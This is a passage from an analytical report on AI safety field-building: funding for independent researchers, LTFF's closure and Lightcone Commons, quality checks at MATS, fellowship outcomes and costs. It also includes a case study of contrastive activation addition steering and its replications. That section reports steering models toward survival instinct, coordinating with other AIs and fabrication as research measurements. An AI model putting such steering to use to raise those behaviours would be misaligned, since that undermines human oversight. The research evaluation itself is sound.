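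Both projects used small or freely available models and depended more on careful thought than on expensive computing. They don't show that a newcomer working alone can expect similar results. Nanda had already done this kind of research at Anthropic and worked with experienced co-authors.

### The case for and against working alone

Independence appeals mainly because researchers can choose their own questions. McCaslin planned to generate ideas, test each for a few hours, then pick the most promising. Few employers would have paid Kunapuli to look for AI safety lessons in ecosystems.

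Some people value this freedom enough to work without pay. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a LessWrong post by someone who began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025, describes about seven months spent mostly applying for jobs and fellowships. The author found this discouraging and began offering unpaid help to existing projects instead. The EA Hotel, which provides free or cheap food and lodging, supported the work. A commenter on the post reported working full-time on AI risk for five years without a salary. This had used up most of their savings, but they felt that not having a job left them free to act on their own judgment.

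The post recommends this path only to people with enough savings, and several readers stressed that condition. One had seen people pressured to quit their jobs or studies even when quitting would have put their families in financial trouble. Another advised having enough money to last at least six months longer than planned, and preferably a year. A third warned from painful experience that living this way limits the choice of partners for anyone who hopes to start a family.

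A grant eases these problems only temporarily. One 2019 LTFF grantee, listed as Jacob L., had left a master's program to work full-time on a forecasting platform for safety researchers. He had already received a half-time salary from one funder and project expenses from another. After logistical problems with other grantmakers, he applied to the LTFF for food, lodging, travel and some financial security over the next 12 months. Gooen wrote in his application that an earlier $20,000 grant had given him the security to be more ambitious, but that he needed longer guarantees before he could offer guarantees to engineers he might hire. Habryka worried that researchers who run short of money start prioritizing short-term income over learning and research.

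Independent researchers also have to find their own direction. One commenter on the LessWrong post spent a long time trying to work out which risks mattered most and what to do about them before realizing that failing to specialize was "slowly killing" them. A MATS fellow largely avoids this problem by joining a mentor's stream. McCaslin seems to have wanted some of the same help, since the application described efforts to find more senior researchers to work with or under.

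All these accounts come from people who applied for grants or chose to join an online discussion. People who gave up and left the field are probably missing, so working independently may be harder than the accounts suggest.

Computing is becoming somewhat easier to get. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which is more than the LTFF's average grant. The credits are for Tinker, the company's model-training service, so they can't cover living expenses.

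### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF's managers announced its closure in August 2026. When the fund began, few others made grants for AI safety, but by 2026 several had large programs for technical research, policy and career changes. The managers also believed they could do more good in their other work. The fund's many small grants needed full-time staff.

Legal problems added to the strain, and not only with grants to individuals. Grants to companies and for work close to politics could also take a disproportionate amount of time and create risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The fund's head found some of these especially exciting, but had increasingly limited the fund to considering grants the Centre could easily handle.

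The managers chose not to pass the fund's name to a new team because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. For the same reason, Sempere's figures are a poor guide to how well the fund's successors will do.

One successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with a seed grant of about $1 million from the LTFF. That would pay for about 24 grants at the LTFF's average grant size. The fund always accepts applications, and its typical grants are $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

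Individuals can still apply, but the new fund puts more emphasis on new organizations. Its team argues that the field has plenty of training programs and too few organizations to employ people. An individual who wants a year to think about theory will therefore compete with founders who hope to hire. The team expects most grants to achieve little or nothing, with a few large successes making up for them. It plans to publish quarterly reports with information on impact, starting before the end of 2026, which could eventually provide better evidence than one person's web searches.

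### How Lightcone Commons combines rankings

The LTFF's managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026. It brings together donors (called funders) and the people who advise them on grants (called evaluators). In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka explains how it works:

1. Each evaluator lists projects in order of priority and says how much money each should get before the next one becomes equally worthwhile.
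2. Each funder does the same for evaluators, projects or both. The money a funder assigns to an evaluator follows that evaluator's list.
3. When several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.
4. If one of them wants to give the project more than the others do, that person pays the extra amount alone.

Suppose funders assign $200,000 to Alice's list and $100,000 to Bob's. Alice wants to give up to $90,000 to project A and the rest to project B. Bob wants to give up to $120,000 to project A and the rest to project C. Alice's budget is twice Bob's, so she pays $60,000 of the first $90,000 for project A and he pays $30,000. Bob then adds another $30,000 alone.

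| | From Alice | From Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Project B | $140,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Project C | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Project A receives the amount its most enthusiastic supporter wanted, not an average of the two amounts. Project C gets money even though Alice left it off her list, because the platform has no vetoes. This should help people with unusual ideas, who need to convince only one evaluator with enough money to assign. It also means that one evaluator's mistake can still get funded even if everyone else recognizes it.

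The method builds on software that Habryka's team helped develop for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds work on long-term risks. That fund's evaluators discuss their opinions in meetings and update their inputs until the last meeting ends. Habryka made such meetings optional in his version.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator earns $800 from a $40,000 grant to an individual and $8,000 from a $400,000 grant to an organization. The larger grant probably doesn't take ten times as long to check, so the fee gives evaluators some reason to neglect small grants. Lightcone waived both fees on the LTFF's money because Habryka and other LTFF managers were taking part as evaluators. This removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators may still favor people they know. The LTFF's former manager said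 this had happened at the LTFF.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. For comparison, the LTFF gave about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. The funders included Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, who planned to give $10 million if others matched it. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants.

Further rounds are due every three months, and successful applicants may wait about another month for the money, which is a long time for someone whose last grant has run out. Funders can therefore give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a researcher $10,000 and the same project wins $30,000 in the next round, $10,000 of the award refills the budget and the researcher receives the other $20,000. If the project wins nothing, the researcher has still had $10,000 to live on.

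## How is the quality of this research checked?

A fellowship project may go through seven checks, starting with the mentor and ending with other researchers who try to reproduce the result. Open collectives and independent researchers usually don't have the first two, so they rely more on checks after publication.

| Check | What it can catch | Who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | A question that others have already answered, or an experiment that can't answer it | Open collectives and independent researchers, unless they find an adviser |
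| Research manager | A stalled project, or a misunderstanding between fellow and mentor | Open collectives and independent researchers |
| Review of the research plan | A weak reason for doing the project, or more work than the time allows | Open collectives (for independent researchers, a funder reads the proposal) |
| Forum comments | Missing caveats, and mistakes visible in the text or graphs | Nobody who publishes openly |
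| Workshop review | Missing earlier work, and claims that go beyond the evidence | Nobody in principle |
| Main-conference review | The same problems, plus missing comparisons and weak statistics | Nobody in principle, but volunteers and people on short grants may not finish a full paper |
| Replication | Results that hold for only one model, dataset or way of measuring | All three, unless somebody chooses to do it |

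### The mentor and the research manager

MATS depends on mentors to judge the science because its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety. *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisers, advisers pick mentors, mentors pick fellows, and fellows often pick their projects. If a mentor misses a technical mistake, the program may have nobody else whose job is to find it.

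Small mistakes, such as a bug in the analysis code, are hard to catch in the time mentors have. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow. One mentor knew the fellow's project only at a high level, while another read the fellow's updates every day and helped write the paper.

That winter, MATS replaced most of its optional coaching with research managers. To estimate the value of the managers' help, Rocket and colleagues asked fellows and mentors how large a grant they would have wanted instead. The median answer was $1,000 for fellows and $3,000 for mentors, and the answers totaled about $184,000 for one 10-week program. The median fellow also reported gaining 10 productive hours over the program, and the median mentor four.

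These are guesses about a hypothetical choice, and much of the value had little to do with checking research. Fellows mentioned encouragement, career advice and help with grant applications. But managers did catch some problems. One mentor said the manager had passed on small misunderstandings and signs of dissatisfaction that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. Fellows may hide such problems from a mentor who will help decide whether they can continue. Managers are less likely to find scientific errors, and 40% of the mentors who had a manager suggested that managers could use more research experience.

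### The research plan

In winter 2023–24, ten former fellows graded the research plans that MATS requires halfway through the program. They gave up to 20 points for the danger the project addressed, 40 for how the research would reduce it, and 40 for the planned work. The median score was 76. A plan could earn 60 points without a workable experiment, so the score depended more on a project's purpose than on its methods.

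MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, part of the unsigned selection analysis from May 2026, compares plan scores with later results in three cohorts. The rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings, and 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04 with whether a fellow later published. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the scores are almost no help in predicting who will publish. The reviews may still help fellows. If reviewers' comments led them to fix weak plans, that would itself weaken the link between a plan's score and the final result.

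MATS fellows used to have to find their own funding for the extension, which Rocket and colleagues valued partly as an external evaluation of the research. The LTFF funded 30 of the 42 fellows who applied. MATS now arranges the funding, so the program has lost a check by people who didn't choose the fellows or their mentors.

### What mentors' ratings measure

The plan scores might look better against a different yardstick, because mentors' ratings have problems of their own.

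In summer 2023, MATS mentors rated how strongly they wanted each fellow's research to continue, from 1 (fine if it stopped) to 10 (very disappointed if it stopped). MATS reported that 94% of fellows received a 7 or higher. A reader replied that people often treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the figure might show only that 6% had failed. MATS answered that 46% had received a 9 or 10.

The dispute was therefore about the 48% who received a 7 or 8. One mentor wrote that they gave these scores to people they were excited about and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. A more generous mentor might have given the same scores to fellows they had doubts about. Without knowing how each mentor used the scale, nobody can say how many of the 48% did well.

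MATS later asked mentors to rate four qualities separately: skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tests whether the ratings are really separate by looking for the one combination of them that accounts for as much of the variation among fellows as possible. In four cohorts, this general factor explained 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% of the variance. It would explain 25% if the four ratings were unrelated and 100% if they always moved together. When all the ratings are about equally correlated, the share depends on their average correlation *r*:

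Share explained = (1 + 3r) / 4

The MATS figures therefore correspond to an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences judgments of their separate qualities. For example, a mentor who admires a fellow's code may overrate their knowledge of AI safety. But the qualities may really be correlated, since a hardworking fellow might improve at all of them. MATS could test which explanation is right by having a different person rate each quality. Mentors do seem to make at least one distinction beyond a general impression, since the second factor explained 21–23% of the variance, compared with the 10–13% or so expected from a general impression alone.

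Average ratings barely changed over the same four cohorts, but MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 22% in the first cohort to 40% in the last. More fellows may have done excellent work, or mentors may have rated more generously, and the rating forms also changed.

Mentors also rate people they chose and work they supervised. A low score can reflect badly on the mentor, and a high one may help them keep a useful collaborator. In winter 2023–24, mentors thought that 43 of 56 fellows (77%) could have a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted one. By May 2026, MATS had recorded a publication of any kind for 33 of 51 fellows from that round (65%), excluding those who returned for a later round. Some fellows may not have wanted to publish, but the mentors were probably too optimistic.

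### Comments and working in public

The exchange about the summer 2023 ratings also revealed a mistake in MATS's published graph. The reader couldn't match the graph to MATS's reply, and MATS discovered that the graph had left out some of the scores of 10. MATS soon posted a corrected version. Forum readers can check work like this quickly and for free, but they can only catch mistakes that are visible on the page.

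Anyone on EleutherAI's server can question an experiment before it is finished, and people who doubt a result can often inspect the code, training data and model. This partly makes up for the lack of a mentor, but nobody is required to check. Although volunteers developed GPT-NeoX-20B in public, everyone missed the bug that lowered its announced scores.

Independent researchers probably depend most on readers to check their work. This worked well for the logit lens because anyone with a copy of GPT-2 could repeat nostalgebraist's experiment. Readers can test much less of a theoretical argument or an experiment on private data.

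### A prizewinning paper

Reviewers at workshops and conferences usually judge the paper without rerunning the experiments. Main-conference reviewers tend to ask for more evidence, but they still rely on what the researchers report. A project that began at MATS in 2023 is an example of what they can miss.

The project was contrastive activation addition (CAA), a way of changing a language model's behavior without retraining it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tested it on two chat models from Meta. Two of the six authors, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, were experienced MATS mentors.

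CAA adds and subtracts vectors, as Chen and colleagues later did with persona vectors, but it gets them from multiple-choice questions instead of full written answers. Each question has two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behavior of interest. The researchers run the model on the question twice, once with each letter added at the end, and record its activations at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations over hundreds of questions. Because the two versions differ by only one letter, the vector should mostly reflect the behavior.

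In one question, for example, the model's developers wanted it to use more slang, and the model had to answer whether it consented. Agreeing counted as corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviors with 50 new questions each. The table shows the average probability that the larger, 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing the behavior.

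| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 20% | 22% | 39% |
| Corrigibility | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Making things up | 42% | 54% | 78% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 44% | 49% | 66% |
| Survival instinct | 28% | 35% | 63% |
| Sycophancy | 56% | 63% | 60% |
| Refusing requests | 56% | 78% | 86% |

Six of the seven behaviors moved in the intended direction both times, but adding the sycophancy vector made the model slightly less sycophantic. The paper nevertheless describes the method as steering all the tested behaviors consistently.

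The results were also mixed when the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote its own answers and GPT-4 scored them. Adding the vector raised the average score for corrigibility from 2.8 to 4.7 but left the score for refusal at 4.6. Steering had a modest effect on general knowledge. The larger model gave the correct answers on MMLU an average probability of 63% without a vector and 57% to 65% with one, depending on the behavior and direction.

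In August 2024, the paper appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, where it received an Outstanding Paper Award and a second award in the area of ethics, bias and fairness. The conference version is credited to Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) because Panickssery was then publishing as Nina Rimsky.

### What later tests found

A month before the conference, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had released a much larger test, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. It used 40 datasets and two models, including the smaller model from the original paper, and looked at each question separately as well as at the averages.

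For each question, they measured how far the model's score (logit) for the target answer exceeded its score for the other answer. They did this with seven multiples of the vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line through the results. An upward slope means steering works on that question, while a downward slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

On several datasets, almost half the questions had a downward slope, which an average can easily hide. Suppose a vector raises the gap between the two scores by 3 points on six questions and lowers it by 2 points on the other four. The average change of +1 looks like success, even though steering backfired on 40% of the questions.

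Tan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the multiple-choice format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was A, and others when it was B, even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the training questions. These vectors probably encoded something about the format along with the behavior. Vectors that worked on the original questions usually still worked after the researchers changed the prompt, but less well when the new prompt made the model behave differently. This is a problem for safety because developers would often want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

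In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 36 datasets, with 500 test questions each. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven worked on average, but about a third of the answers moved in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst.

Braun and colleagues also found a likely reason. Each training question gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The average represents them well when they all point in roughly the same direction. But if one question gives (5, 0) and another gives (−3, 0), the average is (1, 0), which points the wrong way for the second question. They found that vectors worked better on datasets where the differences pointed in similar directions and where the activations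 for the two kinds of answer overlapped less.

Later research supports this explanation. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that one straight direction is often too simple to represent a behavior. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering success across several model families is related to simple measures of how well the two sets of activations separate. Developers may therefore be able to tell in advance which vectors to distrust.

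Other researchers found different limits. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), by Thomas Marshall, Adam Scherlis and EleutherAI's Nora Belrose, points out that CAA adds the same amount no matter how much of the behavior is already present, so the same setting can have different effects in different contexts. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of them. Their study didn't include CAA, but it suggests that testing on only a few models is a wider problem in this area.

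The original paper's main result has held up. CAA does change behavior on average in many cases, and researchers still use it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for example, uses the same averaging method. The claims that CAA gives "precise control" and works consistently look too strong.

Replication revealed the extent of these limits after the mentors had seen the work but before the paper won an award. The sycophancy result was visible in the paper, but the averages hid the larger problem. Tan and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had been too optimistic partly because they lacked error bars. A reviewer could also have asked what share of the 50 questions moved in the right direction, which the team could have answered without a new experiment.

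Replication worked well here partly because Panickssery and colleagues had released their code and used a model that anyone could download, and partly because other people in the field cared about the answer. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-authored the 2024 test, was a MATS mentor that winter.

### Deadlines

A fellow with 10 to 16 weeks has good reason to look for a result that will be easy to publish. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. That share had fallen during the program, after rising during the previous one. Rocket and colleagues took this as a sign that fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of changing direction repeatedly or doing work they couldn't publish. They based this on the change in survey answers and the staff's own impressions.

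This pressure probably discourages fellows from publishing negative results. A fellow whose idea fails in week six can spend the remaining month explaining why or try something else, and a new idea is more likely to lead to a paper that impresses employers. Some MATS mentors encourage fellows to change direction often so that they learn which ideas are promising. That may be good training, but other researchers can repeat the same failures if nobody writes them up.

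Trying many ideas also makes false results more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, a fellow who tries eight worthless ideas has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one apparent success. Readers who see only the successful test can't correct for the other seven.

The effect of deadlines on sample sizes is less clear. Panickssery and colleagues used 50 test questions per behavior, and the two later studies used about 500. An estimate of how often steering works has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points with 50 questions, compared with about 4 with 500. However, making a CAA vector took less than five minutes on one processor, so a larger multiple-choice test would probably not have delayed the paper much. The small sample may have had more to do with what researchers and reviewers considered normal.

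Ten weeks may also be too short for mentors to get much research out of the program. Far fewer mentors than expected said the winter program had advanced their research agenda, which Rocket and colleagues blamed mainly on hopes that were too high for 10 weeks. The extension gives fellows time to run the larger tests they had to skip, though they may prefer to start a new paper.

Replications should suit a short program because the question and the method already exist, but they are rewarded less than original work. The Anthropic fellows who dropped their "misaligned persona" project could have finished it as an independent check on OpenAI's result, but that would have been less useful to people who needed an original paper.

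AI may reduce the work such checks take. *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) examines the trade-off between changing a model's behavior with CAA and preserving its abilities. AI assistants helped write and debug the experiments, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the open-ended answers. With similar help, a fellow might be able to test the result a project depends on before spending 10 weeks building on it.

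## Do the programs change people's careers, and at what cost?

About 80% of MATS alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded an organization in the field, according to the program's call for Summer 2026. MATS had 446 fellows at the time, so that would be roughly 360 people working in safety or security and 45 founders. Both figures could be accurate even if MATS had no effect on anyone's career, because people who apply to a safety fellowship usually want to work in safety already. The evidence on what fellows would have done without MATS is much weaker.

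### Where alumni work

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) answered. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Since joining MATS, 68% had published alignment research, though the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post.

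More than half of the alumni didn't answer, so the true share working on alignment could be far from 78%. It would be lowest if none of the others worked on alignment and highest if all of them did:

Lowest share = 0.46 × 0.78 = 36%

Highest share = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 = 90%

Both extremes are unlikely. The true figure was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the share would be about 57%.

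Christopher Clay tried to get around this problem in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* by looking people up on LinkedIn. Clay covered 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. LinkedIn has its own bias, since someone who has moved to another field may leave an old fellowship off their profile. Clay also judged quickly and without a formal definition whether each job counted as safety, and described the result as directional. Still, the estimate provides some support from outside MATS for the program's current figure.

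Clay also found that 21.5% of these people had done at least one other fellowship, and that 11% of the total had done one afterward (7% at MATS and 20% at ERA). Two programs can therefore count the same person as a success, and some of the people "working in safety" may still be in training.

Some people counted as working full-time on AI safety don't have a job in the usual sense. MATS reported that 61% of fellows were working full-time on AI safety within five months of its spring 2024 extension. But only 6% were at technical safety organizations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% hadn't found employment. If these percentages come from the 18 fellows who answered one of that cohort's surveys, the 6% is one person.

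Anthropic's figure is narrower and easier to check, because the company knows whom it employs. It used to report that over 40% of its first cohort of fellows had joined full-time. It now reports that over 35% of fellows from all past cohorts have joined full-time to work on AI safety. Some might have got the same job by applying directly. But the company learns much more about someone from four months of working together than from an interview, so the program may well have led it to hire people it would otherwise have turned down.

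### What alumni say they gained

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The results appear in MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the unsigned analysis of how MATS selected its Summer 2026 fellows. These were the most common answers to a question about how MATS had helped:

| Benefit | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
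| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

The text below the table says that connections and résumés dominate and that alumni name skills less often, but skills are at the top of the table. The text may be treating résumés, connections and references as one group, which would have 75 mentions against 32 for skills. Skills also came first in the 2024 survey, where 49% of alumni said MATS had improved their research or technical skills in a way that helped them get through job interviews. Another 38% credited what MATS calls "legible career capital", meaning achievements that an employer can easily recognize. (Some people may have chosen both.)

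The 2025 figures on employers are less reliable. Of the 18 respondents in the most recent group, 94% reportedly worked at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company. Even if working on a company's safety team counts as both, it is hard to believe that all 18 worked at leading AI companies. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the results are an upper bound on what MATS achieves.

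The order of the benefits matters because a fellow who becomes a better researcher adds something to the field, while one who only gains a line on a résumé may get a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken. Employers still benefit in the second case, since a selective program has done some of their screening, but the program has then made a search cheaper rather than added a whole career of research.

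### What fellows would have done otherwise

In summer 2023, MATS asked its fellows how they would have spent the summer without the program. Their answers suggest that they would mostly have worked at a technology company, studied independently or done independent research. In a separate optional survey, 17 fellows compared that alternative with the program. Nine said they would have spent their time "somewhat less usefully" without it, and eight said "much less usefully".

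Many fellows would probably have worked on safety without MATS, but the program could have affected how fast they progressed and how good their work was. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has largely accepted this. In a comment on an audit of the programs, Kidd wrote that the main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they get hired. In an earlier comment, Kidd argued that MATS should be compared with a world in which junior researchers apply for their own funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there.

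In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had affected their publications. It had brought publication forward by one to six months for 14% of them and by more than six months for 10%, while 8% said it had made the work much better. Most (78%) said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they would never have written the paper could fairly answer "possibly", so the 78% can't be read as the share of publications that MATS caused.

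The clearest individual cases are new organizations. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A more cautious answer about Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training, was that something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but MATS may have brought it forward by more than a year. Founders can remember how they met and who paid them, so their accounts are better evidence than a ticked box on a survey, but they can't know whether they would have met somewhere else.

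A few people thought MATS had set them back. One thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their previous job. Another said the experience had made them feel they didn't belong in the field and had slowed their involvement. Such people are probably underrepresented among respondents.

In the survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have taken part without any stipend. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, the audit Kidd commented on, Thomas-Walters (2026) considers this possibly the most significant finding in the report, because people that motivated would probably have gone into alignment research anyway. The inference is reasonable, but the answer could also mean that MATS offered these alumni something they couldn't get elsewhere, such as time with a particular mentor. It is clearer evidence that the stipend was not what brought them to the program,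 though a survey of alumni leaves out people who never applied because they needed a salary.

According to Thomas-Walters, a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Surveys of alumni can't test the second condition. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni work in safety, but 50 of them would have done so without the program. If other applicants could have done 20 of the remaining 30 jobs just as well, the program has added 10 researchers to the field, despite its 80% placement rate.

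### Comparing fellows with people who narrowly missed a place

A stronger study would compare fellows with applicants who almost got in. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, looked for such a study at 17 programs, including MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published results for a comparison group of any kind. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave its full cost per outcome. By Thomas-Walters's count, at least $70 million has gone into such programs.

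Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which works when a program ranks applicants by score and admits those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are usually very similar, so if their careers then differ sharply, the program is the likely cause. Thomas-Walters suggests checking whether each person works full-time on safety 18 months after the decision, which researchers could often learn from public profiles without a survey.

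MATS doesn't fit this design neatly, because its mentors make the final choice by ranking applicants, not by applying a cutoff. In Summer 2026, a score did help decide who reached the mentors, and researchers could use that threshold instead. They would then need a modified formula:

Effect of the program = (difference in careers across the threshold) ÷ (difference in admission rates across the threshold)

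But few people near that threshold would have received an offer. Suppose 5% of those just above it got in and nobody just below it did. Even if MATS raised a fellow's chance of a safety career by 30 percentage points, the two groups' rates of safety careers would differ by only 1.5 points, which no realistic sample could detect. The waiting list is a better source of applicants who narrowly missed getting in, and it could also be used to study publications. A clear answer would still take several cohorts.

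Some rejected applicants will join another fellowship a few months later, and comparing them with MATS fellows would then measure the advantage of MATS over the next-best program. If the two programs were equally good, MATS would appear to have no effect, even if neither group would have entered the field without a fellowship. Researchers would need to record what narrowly rejected applicants did next and report separately on those who found no other program.

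Others objected that the design compares the wrong people. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs short training courses, wrote that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A comparison of applicants near the cutoff would leave those three out. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right, so the study would help a donor decide whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60, but would be much less useful for deciding whether the program should exist.

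Random selection would cover the strongest applicants too. A program could pick twice as many good candidates as it has places for and draw lots. Kidd opposed this for MATS because its mentors are volunteers who want to choose the best people, the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and, in Kidd's view, human-level AI may be only a few years away. These are serious reasons not to randomize a whole cohort, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which would not change who gets in.

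Nobody had published such a study as of the audit. ML4Good has said it aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort. According to Kidd, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but has never published them. Donors may therefore know more than the public about whether MATS works.

### What AI Safety Camp spends per new researcher

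The most detailed public estimate of cost concerns AI Safety Camp. In the 2024 assessment that followed participants from three past camps, Arb Research estimated how many people became safety researchers because of the camp and divided the camp's budget by that number:

Cost per new researcher = annual budget ÷ (participants × share who became researchers because of the camp)

Arb assumed about 100 participants a year and used the organizers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000.

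The last term is the hardest to estimate. Of 101 people, 21 first published in the field after the camp. Arb removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction. A survey gave a higher figure, with 4 of 24 respondents (17%) calling the camp pivotal. If none of the non-respondents changed direction, those four would be only 1.6% of all 249 participants. Arb settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

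Arb's headline cost is $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher, which comes from the two middle combinations of budget and rate. The table shows all four, with a row for the pessimistic 1.6%:

| Share who became researchers because of the camp | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

For comparison, Arb calculated that LTFF grants for people to train in AI safety cost an average of $53,000 a year. It generously assumed that every grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field. On the small budget, the camp costs less per new researcher than the grants at all three rates. On the large budget, it costs less only if at least 5.7% of participants become researchers because of it, a rate near the bottom of Arb's range.

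The 1.6% is almost certainly too low, since some people the camp helped must have ignored the survey. But 7.9% could easily be too high. With only 101 people, the margin of error runs from about 4% to 15%, and Arb had no comparison group. As Arb acknowledged, the camp draws people already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight would have published without it.

The comparison also leaves out the participants' time. An LTFF grant pays someone to study, while most camp participants work for little or nothing. At about 130 hours each, 100 participants spend 13,000 hours, or 1,300 to 2,600 hours for each new researcher at Arb's rates. Valued at the same $53,000 for a 2,000-hour year, that time adds $34,000 to $69,000 per researcher. Donors don't pay for this time, and the participants who don't become researchers presumably learn something too, but the camp looks cheap partly because so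 much of the work is unpaid or low-paid.

Who funds the researcher afterward matters more to a donor than any of these differences. Arb estimated that an LTFF grant to a working safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. If a university or company hires the new researcher, the donor has paid only for the start of a career. If the donor also has to fund the research, a few years of grants will cost far more than the camp did.

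The camp commissioned the assessment from Arb, whose directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp with friends in its community. Sam Holton, the lead author, investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organizers could comment before publication. The report names Leech as a typical example of the researchers the camp produces. On the other hand, Arb published the 1.6% figure, which the camp had reason to dislike, and gave its inputs so that anyone could redo the calculation. In Thomas-Walters's audit, the camp was the only one of the 17 programs that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd suggested that the camp did so because it had trouble raising money and needed the evidence more than better-funded programs did.

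### What a MATS fellow costs

Nobody has published a similar calculation for MATS. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* implied that adding one person to a MATS cohort cost about $20,000 to $25,000, but didn't explain the figure. It is now out of date, because the stipend and compute budget for an Autumn 2026 fellow came to about $32,500 for the 10 weeks, not counting housing, staff or the extension.

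At $32,500 a fellow, MATS would match the LTFF's $53,000 under Arb's formula only if it caused 61% of its fellows to become researchers. If it caused 10% to do so, the top of Arb's range for the camp, each new researcher would cost $325,000.

This verdict is too harsh on MATS, because much of the money pays for research. Fellows use the compute budget to run experiments, and their papers have value whether or not anyone's career changes. The program may also speed up people who would have entered the field anyway, a benefit the formula gives no value to. Starting a strong researcher a year earlier could be worth more than a weak researcher's whole career. But if MATS justifies its cost by speed and quality, it should be judged by how much sooner fellows do good work, which a placement rate doesn't measure.

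### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building nonprofit, commissioned models meant to measure this kind of benefit. Its model of student programs counts "quality-adjusted research years" instead of people. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). A year counts for more if the researcher is better or the topic is more relevant, and for less if the work is done later.

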